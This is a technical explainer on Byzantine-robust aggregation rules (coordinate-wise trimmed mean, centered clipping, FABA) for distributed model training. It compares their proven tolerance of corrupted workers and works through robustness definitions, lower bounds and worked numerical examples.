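# Trimmed mean, centered clipping and FABA: how many corrupted workers each can tolerate

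## Distributed training and the damage a corrupted worker can do

Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, centered clipping and FABA are three rules for combining the messages of many computers that train one machine-learning model together. Each replaces the plain average, which a single faulty or malicious computer can push to any value. The rules belong to a field called Byzantine-robust learning, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. Published figures for the share of bad computers that each rule tolerates range from one in ten to just under one half, with two conflicting figures each for centered clipping and FABA. The meaning of these figures depends on how the training works and on what a bad computer may do to it.

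### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them until the loss, a measure of the model's errors on a set of data, is small. It does this using the gradient, a list of the same length that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss.

Engineers spread training over many machines mostly for speed. *FABA* (Xia, Tao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a batch of 512 training examples divided among 16 machines, so that each handles only 32. In federated learning, another reason is that the data stay on people's phones and computers.

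The standard arrangement has one server and W workers. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters x to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server merges the W messages y₁, …, y_W into a single vector and takes a step of size γ against it:

x_new = x − γ · Agg(y₁, …, y_W)

Agg is the aggregator, the rule that combines all the messages into one update before the next round begins. In ordinary training it is the mean, the sum of the messages divided by W.

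### What one false message does to an average

Xia and colleagues need one line to show that the mean offers no protection at all. Suppose worker 1 is malicious and its operator wants the average to come out as some vector r. Worker 1 sends

y₁ = W·r − y₂ − … − y_W

When the server adds up the messages, everything the other workers sent cancels, W·r remains, and division by W gives r.

Suppose a server trains a model with a single parameter by averaging gradients from three workers. Two of them send the true gradients 2 and 4, whose average is 3. The third worker's operator wants the server's average to be −5, so that worker sends 3 × (−5) − 2 − 4 = −21. The server then computes (2 + 4 − 21)/3 = −5. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.5 when it should have fallen by 0.3, and the loss goes up. In a model with a million parameters, the corrupted worker can use the same calculation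 for every coordinate.

Giving suspicious workers less weight does not help either. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights withstands even one malicious worker. If the server in the example gives the two good workers a weight of 0.45 each and the third a weight of 0.1, the third worker can send −77 and the result is again −5. A smaller weight only means that the attacker must send a larger false value. Adding honest workers does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can scale the message up with W. A weight of zero would work, but the server would first have to identify the corrupted worker.

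A check on size can catch a number like −77, but an experiment by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, suggests that it would miss other harmful messages. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines and falsified the labels on two of them (5%), so that every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. The two machines computed their gradients in the normal way from the false labels, so their messages had moderate values. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. With the trimmed mean, it was 86.9%.

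### Where corrupted messages come from

Xia and colleagues list outside attacks, dishonest participants, hardware faults and network trouble as sources of corruption. Among the hardware faults is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of pre-training, or one every nine days. That fits an estimate by Google's Gemini team, quoted in *TrainSDC* (2026), of one event every one to two weeks. Meta's figure covers only faults that stopped a job and were then traced, so others may have gone unnoticed. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that such faults can look like harmless numerical noise, but can also corrupt gradients badly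 enough to make training diverge.

Dishonest participants become a practical concern once strangers can join a training run. *Agora* (2026) describes a run open to anyone, which trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Its contributors hold pieces of the model rather than whole copies, so the setup of one server receiving W complete gradients does not apply directly. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with unvetted participants who each held a full copy. They still average the contributions, but first rescale each one relative to the median size so that no single participant can dominate the result. That would stop the −21 in the example above, but not a message of normal size that points in the wrong direction. To catch such messages, the project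 relies on a validator that tests on small samples of data whether a contribution lowers the loss.

### The adversary and the notation

Theorists do not model these causes one by one. They assume the worst about a bad worker and ask what they can still prove; any guarantee then covers the milder cases too. An *honest worker* follows the training procedure on its own unaltered data. A *corrupted* or *Byzantine worker* may send the server any message at all. (By this definition Yin and colleagues' two machines with false labels were corrupted, although they ran the procedure correctly.)

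The corrupted workers also know the aggregator and the messages of all the honest workers, and they may coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is the message nearest the overall average. This works against one corrupted worker but fails against two that coordinate. Suppose three honest workers send 2, 3 and 4. One corrupted worker sends 391, which is too extreme for the server to pick, and the other sends 100. The average of all five messages is then exactly 100, so the server picks the second corrupted worker's message.

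The server itself is reliable. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, also assume that the same workers stay corrupted throughout training. They show that no method could be sure of reaching the optimum if the corruption could move to different workers every round. The server does not know which workers are corrupted, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, assume that it does not know how many there are either. Both the trimmed mean and FABA take an assumed share of corrupted workers as a setting, so in practice someone has to guess that share.

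The papers use a different letter for almost everything. The notation here follows Peng and colleagues where they have a symbol:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the three-worker example |
|---|---|---|
| W | number of workers | 3 |
| R | number of honest workers | 2 |
| P = W − R | number of corrupted workers | 1 |
| δ = P/W | corrupted fraction | 1/3 |
| ȳ | honest mean: the average of the R honest messages | 3 |
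| M | honest spread: the largest distance from an honest message to ȳ | 1 |

The honest mean ȳ is the natural target because, when some workers are corrupted, training aims to lower the average loss over the honest ones. If every honest worker sends an exact gradient, ȳ is the gradient of that average loss. The server cannot compute ȳ directly because it doesn't know which workers to leave out. An aggregator can only approximate ȳ, and its error is the distance between its output and ȳ.

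We can measure that error in multiples of M, the honest spread. In the example the plain average missed ȳ by 8, which is eight times M, and a larger false value would have made it eight thousand times M. A good rule keeps the error below ρM whatever the corrupted workers send, where ρ is a fixed number called the contraction constant. We can't reasonably expect a bound that doesn't depend on M, because the server has little reason to reject a false message that is about as close to ȳ as the honest messages are. The more the honest workers disagree, the further a false message can be from ȳ without standing out.

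### Why honest workers disagree

Part of the disagreement is *noise*. A worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, so the result differs from its full gradient by a random error. The typical size of this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Worker momentum is meant to reduce the error by averaging over time, with each worker sending a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one.

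The rest is *heterogeneity*. Workers hold different data, so even their exact gradients differ. Peng and colleagues bound this difference by ξ, the greatest possible distance between any honest worker's exact gradient and the average of the honest workers' exact gradients. M is at most ξ when there is no noise, but can be larger when there is.

Two toy examples from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi illustrate the difference. In their 2021 paper, each worker's message is +1 or −1 at random. If each worker instead averages a hundred independent draws, its message will typically lie within about 0.1 of the true mean, zero. In their 2020 paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, half the workers (give or take one) permanently hold the value +1 and the others −1. The two cases look alike in a single round, but in the second, a worker that holds +1 will still send +1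 however many draws it averages.

Real data can behave like the second case. In one test setting, Peng and colleagues split images of the ten handwritten digits so that each worker holds only one digit. A step against the gradient from the worker with the sevens makes the model more likely to predict "seven", and a larger batch or a longer running average only gives a more precise estimate of the same one-sided gradient. The model learns to tell the digits apart only when the workers' gradients are combined.

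If only one worker has sevens, its message resembles no other worker's. A rule that looks for outliers may discard it every time, and the model may then never learn to recognize a seven. According to the bucketing paper, the server cannot tell whether an unusual update is an attack or carries rare, useful data. Attackers can also exploit the differences between workers' data without sending anything unusual. In the paper's "mimic" attack, every corrupted worker copies the messages of one chosen honest worker, whose data then count several times over. No filter can detect the copies by their content, since each is identical to an honest message.

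Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, tested the two sources of disagreement between workers, gradient noise and differences in data, separately. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers and replaced the average with robust rules, including the trimmed mean. When the workers held similar data but computed each gradient from a single image, noise dominated and the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but with worker momentum they came close to it. When the workers held very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging. The experiment did not include centered clipping or FABA, but the explanation does not depend on the rule, since momentum reduces only the differences between messages that are due to chance.

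### Three replacements for the average

Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analyzed for distributed training in 2018, treats each coordinate separately. It drops a chosen fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. FABA, which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2019, averages all the messages and deletes the one farthest from that average. It repeats this on the remaining messages until the number deleted equals the assumed number of corrupted workers, then returns the average of what is left. Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a guess at the honest mean, by default the previous round's result. It computes the difference between each message and the guess, and shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ. It then moves the guess by the average of all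 the differences, including those it didn't shorten. Because it deletes nothing, every worker always keeps some influence, including the worker with the sevens and any corrupted workers.

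## What it means to tolerate a fraction of corrupted workers

An aggregator tolerates a given fraction of corrupted workers if its error stays bounded whatever those workers send. Researchers have proved such bounds for all three rules, but using different measures of the disagreement among honest workers. The same output on the same messages can therefore have an error of 1% by one measure and 10% by another.

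### Three definitions

Peng and colleagues call an aggregator *ρ-robust* if, for any W messages of which R come from honest workers,

‖Agg(y₁, …, y_W) − ȳ‖ ≤ ρ · M

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the left side is the error. The same ρ must work for every possible set of messages and every choice of the R honest workers.

If the honest workers all send the same message, M is zero and the aggregator must return exactly that message. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) use this as a sanity check for a closely related definition, which replaces M with the largest distance between two honest messages. Comparative gradient elimination, a rule that drops the longest messages and averages the rest, fails the check. Suppose eight honest workers send 1 and two corrupted workers send 0. The rule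 drops two of the 1s and averages the rest to get 0.75. The error is 0.25 while M is zero, so no ρ is large enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues also leave out centered clipping, which they say may meet the definition only approximately and needs prior knowledge of the noise and a starting guess whose error the server can bound.

Karimireddy and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that introduced centered clipping, treat the messages as random. They assume that the honest messages are independent and that the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most s². (They write ρ² for this, which has nothing to do with the contraction constant.) An aggregator is *(δ_max, c)-robust* if, for every δ up to δ_max,

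E‖Agg(y₁, …, y_W) − ȳ‖² ≤ c · δ · s²

where E stands for the expected value. This is stricter than Peng and colleagues' definition in one respect: at δ = 0 the right side is zero, so without corrupted workers the aggregator must return the plain average. It is looser in two others. The error may be large in an occasional unlucky round, and the aggregator may use s as an input. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues closed the second gap with an "agnostic" version, in which the aggregator may know δ but not the spread. Their reason is that the spread keeps changing during training while δ stays the same. Centered clipping does not meet the agnostic version, because a suitable clipping radius depends on the spread.

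The third definition comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregator is *(f, κ)-robust*, where f is their letter for the number of corrupted workers P, if

‖Agg(y₁, …, y_W) − ȳ‖² ≤ κ · V

Here V is the average squared distance ‖y_w − ȳ‖² over the honest workers. Like Peng and colleagues' definition, this one involves no probability and covers every choice of honest workers. The two differ only in how they measure spread.

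### Converting one bound into another

V is at most M², because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A bound with κ therefore implies a bound with ρ = √κ.

Converting in the other direction can give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose eight honest workers send 0 and a ninth sends 9. The honest mean is 1 and the farthest message lies 8 away, so M² = 64. The squared distances are eight 1s and one 64, which average to V = 8. A rule that misses the honest mean by 4 has an error of only M/2, but its squared error of 16 is twice V. In general, a ρ-robust aggregator is (f, κ)-robust with κ = Rρ², where R is the number of honest workers. Peng and colleagues correctly point out that their definition implies the other one, but the implied κ grows with R. With 1,000 honest workers and ρ = 0.1, κ is 10.

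The gap between the two measures is widest when one worker's data are unlike everyone else's. If only one worker has pictures of sevens, it may determine M by itself, but it contributes only one of the R terms in V. A bound in terms of M therefore allows the largest errors, relative to how much honest workers typically disagree, when the data are this uneven, which is also when robust rules have the most trouble.

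Distances between pairs of messages are easier to convert. The largest distance between two honest messages lies between M and 2M, so Farhadkhani and colleagues' definition agrees with Peng and colleagues' up to a factor of two. The average squared distance over all pairs, including each message paired with itself, is exactly 2V. Allouah and colleagues use this to show that an (f, κ)-robust aggregator satisfies the definition with c = κ/(2δ).

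Dividing by δ gives some rules a large c when δ is small. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least 1/3 for the coordinate-wise median as soon as one worker is corrupted, however many honest ones there are. With one corrupted worker in a thousand, the conversion then gives a c of at least 167. The median has a good bound on κ, but that bound does not shrink as corruption becomes rare.

### No rule withstands a corrupted half

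Under any of these definitions, δ must be below 1/2. To prove this, take ten workers, five of them corrupted, and let workers 1 to 5 send 0 and workers 6 to 10 send 1.

1. The aggregator's output depends only on the ten messages.
2. Corrupted workers can send anything, including what an honest worker might send, so either group of five could be the corrupted one.
3. If workers 1 to 5 are honest, then ȳ = 0 and M = 0, so the output must be 0.
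4. If workers 6 to 10 are honest, then ȳ = 1 and M = 0, so the output must be 1.

The messages are identical in both situations, so the output is too, and it cannot be both 0 and 1. Raising ρ does not help, because ρ multiplies zero. The same argument applies with six corrupted workers if four workers send 0, four send 1, and the other two send arbitrary values.

Peng and colleagues prove this by rearranging the messages among the workers. Allouah and colleagues keep each worker's message the same and change only which workers count as honest, as in the example above. Their proof also covers rules that treat workers unequally, such as one that always uses worker 1's message.

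The same problem arises when honest workers agree only approximately. Suppose the first group's messages all lie within 0.01 of zero and the second group's within 0.01 of a million. Then M is at most 0.02 in both situations, and any output is wrong by almost half a million in at least one of them. The ratio of error to spread is about 25 million, and the attackers can make it as large as they like by moving the two groups further apart. Randomness doesn't help the server either. If it picks one of the two groups by coin toss, its expected error is about half a million in both situations.

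### The smallest possible error below one half

The same argument gives a lower bound on ρ when most workers are honest. Suppose two of the ten workers are corrupted, and that eight workers send 0 and two send 1.

If the eight workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, M is zero and the output must be 0. Suppose instead that the honest workers are the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0, while the other two that sent 0 are corrupted. The honest mean is then 2/8 = 0.25, and the honest messages farthest from it are the 1s, so M is 0.75. The output is still 0 because the messages have not changed, so the error is 0.25 and the ratio of error to M is 1/3. Therefore, no aggregator can be ρ-robust with ρ below 1/3 when two workers in ten are corrupted.

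For general δ, the honest mean in the second situation is δ/(1 − δ), and M is the larger of δ and 1 − 2δ, divided by 1 − δ. The ratio of the two gives Peng and colleagues' bound:

ρ ≥ min{ δ/(1 − 2δ), 1 }

The 1 applies from δ = 1/3 onward, because the honest workers who sent 0 are then at least as far from the mean as those who sent 1. They therefore determine M, and their distance from ȳ is exactly the error.

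Learning the honest spread M would not let the server avoid this bound, even though M was 0 in the first situation and 0.75 in the second. Suppose two workers send −1, two send +1 and six send 0, and either the −1 pair or the +1 pair is corrupted. M is 0.75 in both cases, but the honest mean is +0.25 if the −1 pair is corrupted and −0.25 if the +1 pair is. Any output misses at least one of these means by at least 0.25, so the ratio is again at least 1/3.

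Allouah and colleagues apply the two-situation argument to their own definition and find κ ≥ δ/(1 − 2δ). The formula is familiar, but κ limits the *squared* error, so the error itself is at least √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) times √V. For ten workers the two lower bounds compare as follows:

| Corrupted workers | δ | Error is at least this multiple of M | Error is at least this multiple of √V |
|---|---|---|---|
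| 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.5 | no bound possible | no bound possible |

The difference is starker for small δ. If one worker in a hundred is corrupted, the same unavoidable error on the same messages is about 1% of M but 10% of √V.

The best possible error is thus of order δ when the maximum is bounded and of order √δ when only the average is bounded, because a bound on the average still lets a few honest messages lie very far out. If a fraction δ of them lie at distance d, they add about δd² to V, so d can be as large as √(V/δ). The server cannot distinguish these messages from corrupted ones, and including or excluding them moves the mean by about δd = √(δV). If every honest message has to lie within M, the same uncertainty moves the mean by only about δM. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of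 δs² on the squared error for random messages, which is why their definition has δ and not δ² on its right side.

Minimum diameter averaging attains an error of order δ in any number of dimensions. The server finds the R messages whose largest pairwise distance is smallest and averages them. Let D be the largest distance between two honest messages. The honest group is one of the candidates, so the largest distance within the chosen group is at most D. If δ is below 1/2, the two groups share at least one message, so any message in one is within 2D of any message in the other. The groups differ in at most P members, so their averages differ by at most 2D · P/R, which is the bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues give. Since D is at most 2M, ρ is at most 4δ/(1 − δ), never more than four times the lower bound.

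The rule is hard to use because it must compare more than 10²⁸ groups when 40 of 100 workers are corrupted. Still, its ρ stays below 4 for every δ below 1/2, so if another rule's bound goes to infinity as δ approaches 1/2, the cause is that rule or its proof. Under the average measure, no rule can avoid this growth. With 101 workers, 50 of them corrupted, any rule's error can reach seven times √V.

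### What a large ρ allows

Every honest message lies within M of the honest mean, so a server that could identify one honest worker and copy its message would achieve ρ = 1. A theorem with ρ equal to 1 or more gives no better guarantee than that. If each worker holds one digit, such a theorem still allows an update as one-sided as the gradient from the worker with only sevens. By the lower bound, no rule can guarantee ρ below 1 once a third of the workers are corrupted.

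Such a theorem may not guarantee a step in the right direction. If two honest workers send 2 and 4, then ȳ = 3 and M = 1, and an aggregator with ρ = 4 may output −1. If they send 10 and −4, the mean is still 3 but M is 7, and even an aggregator with ρ = 0.5 may output −0.5. Whether a given ρ is small enough depends on how M compares with the length of ȳ.

A proven constant can also be large because the proof is loose. For the coordinate-wise median, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a bound that grows with the number of workers or of parameters. With 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, and a million parameters, it limits the error to 11.2 times the largest distance between honest messages. A year later, Allouah and colleagues proved a bound for the same median that does not grow in this way. In the same case, it limits the error to 1.9 times that distance.

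### Proven thresholds and breakdown points

The word "threshold" can refer to three different things. A *proven threshold* is the corrupted fraction below which a particular proof bounds a rule's error. A *breakdown point* is the fraction at which corrupted workers can actually make the rule's error unbounded relative to the honest spread. The third is the limit of 1/2, which holds for every rule that uses only the workers' messages.

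The threshold proven for a rule can change with later work, as happened with Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues that returns the message closest to its nearest neighbors. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound for Krum when δ is below 1/4 and the messages are first averaged in small random groups. Allouah and colleagues then proved a bound for a slight variant of Krum, without the averaging step, for every δ below 1/2, so the variant does not fail at 1/4.

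Karimireddy and colleagues invite this misreading in their 2021 paper, where they call δ_max the "breakdown point" and give centered clipping a δ_max of 0.1. In the terms used here, 0.1 is a proven threshold. It comes from the constants in their proof, which they say they did not try to optimize, and they say there is room to bring δ_max closer to 0.5.

Establishing a breakdown point requires both a proof and an attack. The plain average has a breakdown point of 1/W, because a single worker can move it anywhere. For the coordinate-wise median, Allouah and colleagues' proof works for every δ below 1/2, and the impossibility argument gives an attack at 1/2, so the breakdown point is 1/2. If a proof stops at 0.1 or 1/3, the breakdown point may lie anywhere from there up to 1/2, and only an attack that produces unbounded error can show that it is less than 1/2. Two different published thresholds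 for the same rule can therefore both be correctly proven, even though the rule has only one breakdown point.

A rule with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. If six honest workers send +1 and five send −1, the median returns +1, although the mean is about 0.09. Karimireddy and colleagues trace this weakness to classical robust statistics, which focused mostly on keeping the output finite. They added the constant c to their definition to measure quality as well. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "breakdown point" to a whole training run, where even the best algorithm can break down when fewer than half the workers are corrupted.

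### When the server knows more than the messages

The impossibility proof requires that the server cannot rule out either situation. Suppose that five workers send 0 and five send a million, but the server also knows, from a source the attackers cannot influence, that the honest mean lies within 10 of zero. The second situation is then impossible, and the proof fails. The server could ignore all the messages and output 0. Its error would be at most 10 even with nine out of ten workers corrupted, and if M were also 10, that would count as ρ = 1 at δ = 0.9.

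The server can do better by using the messages. To sketch the idea behind centered clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all honest messages lie within a known distance of zero. The server shortens any message longer than that distance to that length, then averages them all. If the distance is 10 and two workers in ten are corrupted, each corrupted message ends up within 20 of the honest mean, so together they shift the average by at most 0.2 × 20 = 4.

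A theorem that assumes a good starting point is therefore not subject to the limit of 1/2, and its threshold is not directly comparable with one from a theorem without that assumption. Centered clipping starts by default from the previous round's result. Corrupted workers influenced that result, so its closeness to the honest mean has to be proved. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for a single clipping step assumes that the expected squared distance from the starting point to ȳ is at most s².

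The server can also use its own data as side information. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) keep a small trusted sample on the server and test each worker's gradient on it. If a step along the gradient would lower the loss on the sample, the worker gets a weight in proportion to the improvement, blended with its earlier weights. If the loss would rise, the server ignores the gradient for that round. They prove convergence to within a residual error as long as at least one worker is honest in each round, even if different workers are corrupted in different rounds. No method can handle this case from the workers' messages alone. The validator in Covenant-72B uses the same kind of side information.

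The guarantee weakens as the share of honest workers falls. The main term in Molodtsov and colleagues' bound is proportional to W/R, so it is ten times as large when only one of ten workers is honest as when all ten are. One part of the residual error shrinks as the trusted sample grows, but another reflects how much the honest workers' data differ, and a larger sample does not remove it. If the sample contains no sevens, a gradient from the worker who holds them may well raise the loss on the sample, and the server will then discard that gradient.

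## Coordinate-wise trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean splits the job of combining W messages into D separate jobs, where D is the number of parameters in the model. In each coordinate the server sorts the W values it received, drops the P largest and the P smallest, and averages the rest. If the sorted values are v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_W, the output in that coordinate is

(v_(P+1) + … + v_(W−P)) / (W − 2P)

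Suppose five workers send messages with two coordinates, and worker 5 is corrupted:

| Worker | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 (corrupted) | 100 | −100 |

In the first coordinate, the server drops 0 and 100 and averages 1, 8 and 9 to get 6. In the second, it drops −100 and 9 and averages 0, 1 and 8 to get 3. The output (6, 3) has an error of about 2.1 from the honest mean (4.5, 4.5), while the honest spread M is about 5.7. The plain average would be (23.6, −16.4).

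No worker sent a message close to (6, 3). The nearest, (8, 0) and (9, 1), are both 3.6 away. The server dropped worker 1's value in one coordinate and worker 3's in the other, so the output's two coordinates come from different sets of workers. With three coordinates, the output may not even be a weighted average of the messages. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the server trims one value from each end, the output is (0, 0, 0), but the coordinates of any weighted average of these messages add up to 1.

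Because it works by coordinate, the trimmed mean can also have a guarantee when every message contains a false entry. The analysis in *Phocas* (2018) counts corruption separately in each coordinate, so the false values may come from different workers in different coordinates.

### Why the threshold is exactly one half

Trimming removes 2P of the W values, so any remain only if P is less than W/2. No rule can tolerate P ≥ W/2. Proving that the breakdown point is 1/2 therefore only requires bounding the error for every P below W/2.

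The proof rests on one fact: a corrupted value that survives the trimming always lies between two honest values. Suppose a corrupted value survives. The server dropped P values that are at least as large. The survivor is itself one of the P corrupted values, so at most P − 1 of the dropped values are corrupted and at least one is honest. The same count at the lower end gives an honest value that is at least as small. A corrupted worker can therefore send an extreme value, which the server drops, or a value within the honest range, which can do only limited damage. (The count works only if the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are corrupted workers.)

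Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, give the smallest example of how a corrupted worker can distort the trimmed mean. Two honest workers send g₁ and g₂, and a corrupted third worker sends a value in between. The server drops one value from each end, which removes both honest values and keeps the false one. The error can be as large as half the distance between g₁ and g₂, which equals M. No other rule has a better worst case at δ = 1/3.

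### The error in one coordinate

Peng and colleagues use this fact to derive a bound. In a single coordinate, let m be the honest spread, so that every honest value is within m of the honest mean. They consider two cases.

If no corrupted value survives, the W − 2P survivors are all honest, and the server has dropped P honest values. The deviations of all honest values from their mean add up to zero, so the survivors' deviations add up to minus those of the P dropped values, which is at most P·m in size. Division by W − 2P gives an error of at most

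P·m/(W − 2P) = δ/(1 − 2δ) · m

If k corrupted values survive, there are two contributions to the error:

1. Each surviving corrupted value lies between honest values and is therefore within m of the honest mean. Since k is at most P, these values contribute at most δ/(1 − 2δ) · m.
2. The k survivors have taken the places of k honest values, so the server has dropped P + k honest values, which is at most 2P. By the same zero-sum argument, the honest survivors contribute at most 2δ/(1 − 2δ) · m.

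The total is 3δ/(1 − 2δ) · m. With two corrupted workers in ten, this equals m, which is no better than copying one honest worker's value.

The factor of 3 comes from the proof, not from the rule. Raising one value in a list lowers no entry of the sorted list, so it cannot lower the trimmed mean. Corrupted workers who want the highest possible output can therefore do no better than send enormous values. The server drops all of these, along with the P smallest honest values, so this is the case in which no corrupted values survive. The same argument applies if they want the lowest possible output. The error is therefore at most δ/(1 − 2δ) · m, and also at most m, because in this worst case the output is an average of honest values.

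This equals Peng and colleagues' lower bound for any aggregator. For a model with a single parameter, the trimmed mean is the best possible rule by their measure. When two of ten workers are corrupted, its worst error is a third of m. The example above has the same fraction of corrupted workers, one in five, and worker 5 caused this worst error in both coordinates, 1.5 when m was 4.5.

### From one coordinate to many

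The squared length of the error is the sum of the squared errors in all coordinates. To bound this sum, Peng and colleagues need to compare the spreads m in the separate coordinates with the overall spread M. None of them exceeds M, so their squares add up to at most D·M². Alternatively, the largest squared deviation in a coordinate is at most the sum of all R honest workers' squared deviations there, and adding these over all coordinates gives at most R·M². The smaller of the two applies, so their final constant is

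ρ = 3δ/(1 − 2δ) · min{√D, √R}

Real models have far more parameters than there are workers, so in practice the extra factor is √R. This factor appears because a different worker may be farthest out in each coordinate, so the coordinate-wise maxima can add up to much more than any one worker's total.

Averages do not have this problem. The average squared distance V is exactly the sum of its values in the separate coordinates. If the squared error in each coordinate is at most κ times V in that coordinate, the same κ holds for the whole vector, however many coordinates it has. Allouah and colleagues therefore need to prove a bound for only one coordinate:

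1. Because the honest deviations add up to zero, the error is 1/(W − 2P) times the difference between two sums: the deviations of the surviving corrupted values and those of the dropped honest values.
2. There are at most P values of the first kind and 2P of the second. The square of a sum of 3P terms is at most 3P times the sum of their squares.
3. If q corrupted values survive, the server must have dropped at least q honest values at each end. Each surviving corrupted value can therefore have its own pair of dropped honest values, one above it and one below. One of the two is at least as far from the honest mean as the corrupted value is.
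4. The squares of the corrupted deviations therefore add up to no more than those of the dropped honest ones, and these add up to at most R·V.

Multiplying the factors gives 3P · 2R/(W − 2P)², or

κ = 6P/(W − 2P) · (1 + P/(W − 2P)) = 6δ(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)²

Since V is at most M², taking the square root also gives a contraction constant:

ρ ≤ √(6δ(1 − δ))/(1 − 2δ)

With nine honest workers and one corrupted one, Peng and colleagues' constant is 1.125 and Allouah and colleagues' is 0.92. With 900 honest workers and 100 corrupted ones, Peng and colleagues' constant rises to 11.25, while Allouah and colleagues' stays at 0.92. When the model has at least as many parameters as there are honest workers, Allouah and colleagues' bound is smaller whenever at least one worker is corrupted.

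Their constant is not the last word either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) has a bound of the same form with a 2 in place of the 6, although *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the 6. The argument about enormous values removes the remaining slack. In the worst case the server keeps the R − P largest honest values and drops the P smallest. If the average of the kept values is e above the honest mean, the average of the dropped ones must be e(R − P)/P below it. A gap of that size between the two groups makes V at least e²(R − P)/P in that coordinate, so

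e² ≤ P/(R − P) · V = δ/(1 − 2δ) · V

Summing over the coordinates gives κ = δ/(1 − 2δ). This equals the lower bound Allouah and colleagues proved for every rule, so by their measure no rule can do better than the trimmed mean, whatever the number of dimensions.

By the maximum measure it is not. Suppose nine honest workers each hold images of one digit. In a simplified model with nine parameters, each honest worker sends 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the others. A corrupted tenth worker sends only zeros. In every coordinate the server sees a single 1 and nine 0s. It drops the 1 and one of the 0s, so the output is zero everywhere. The honest mean is 1/9 in every coordinate and has length 1/3, so the error is 1/3. M is about 0.94, and the ratio is 0.35, which equals √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) at δ = 0.1. The model does not move at all, although every value the corrupted worker sent could have come from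 an honest worker.

The bounds on ρ at δ = 0.1 compare as follows for a model with many parameters:

| Bound | Formula for ρ | 9 honest, 1 corrupted | 900 honest, 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 3δ√R/(1 − 2δ) | 1.125 | 11.25 |
| Allouah and colleagues | √(6δ(1 − δ))/(1 − 2δ) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* | √(2δ(1 − δ))/(1 − 2δ) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
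| Exact worst case of the trimmed mean | √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ/(1 − 2δ) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The growth with the number of workers is therefore an artifact of one proof, but the gap between the last two rows is real. For small δ, the trimmed mean's worst error is of order √δ times M, while minimum diameter averaging achieves order δ. Peng and colleagues' summary of training errors lists the trimmed mean's squared error as of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which matches their lower bound's order in δ. That entry omits the factor min{D, R}, so with many parameters and many workers, the squared error of a single aggregation can be of order δ rather than δ².

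### Where a factor of √D comes from

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) state in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the trimmed mean's error can be of order σ√(δD), which grows with the number of parameters D. This appears to contradict the above. *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent* (2022) gives the same dependence on D.

They measure disagreement differently. Their σ² is the largest variance along any single direction (the spectral norm of the covariance matrix), while V is the total variance, summed over all D coordinates. If honest messages vary equally in every direction, both statements describe the same error, because V = Dσ² and therefore √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) · √V = √(δD/(1 − 2δ)) · σ.

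Zhu and colleagues give the example of Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. In a model with a million parameters, σ is 1 but √V is 1,000. At δ = 0.1 the trimmed mean's error is at most 0.35 times √V, or 354 times σ. A typical honest message is about 1,000σ from the mean, so this bound is about a third of that distance.

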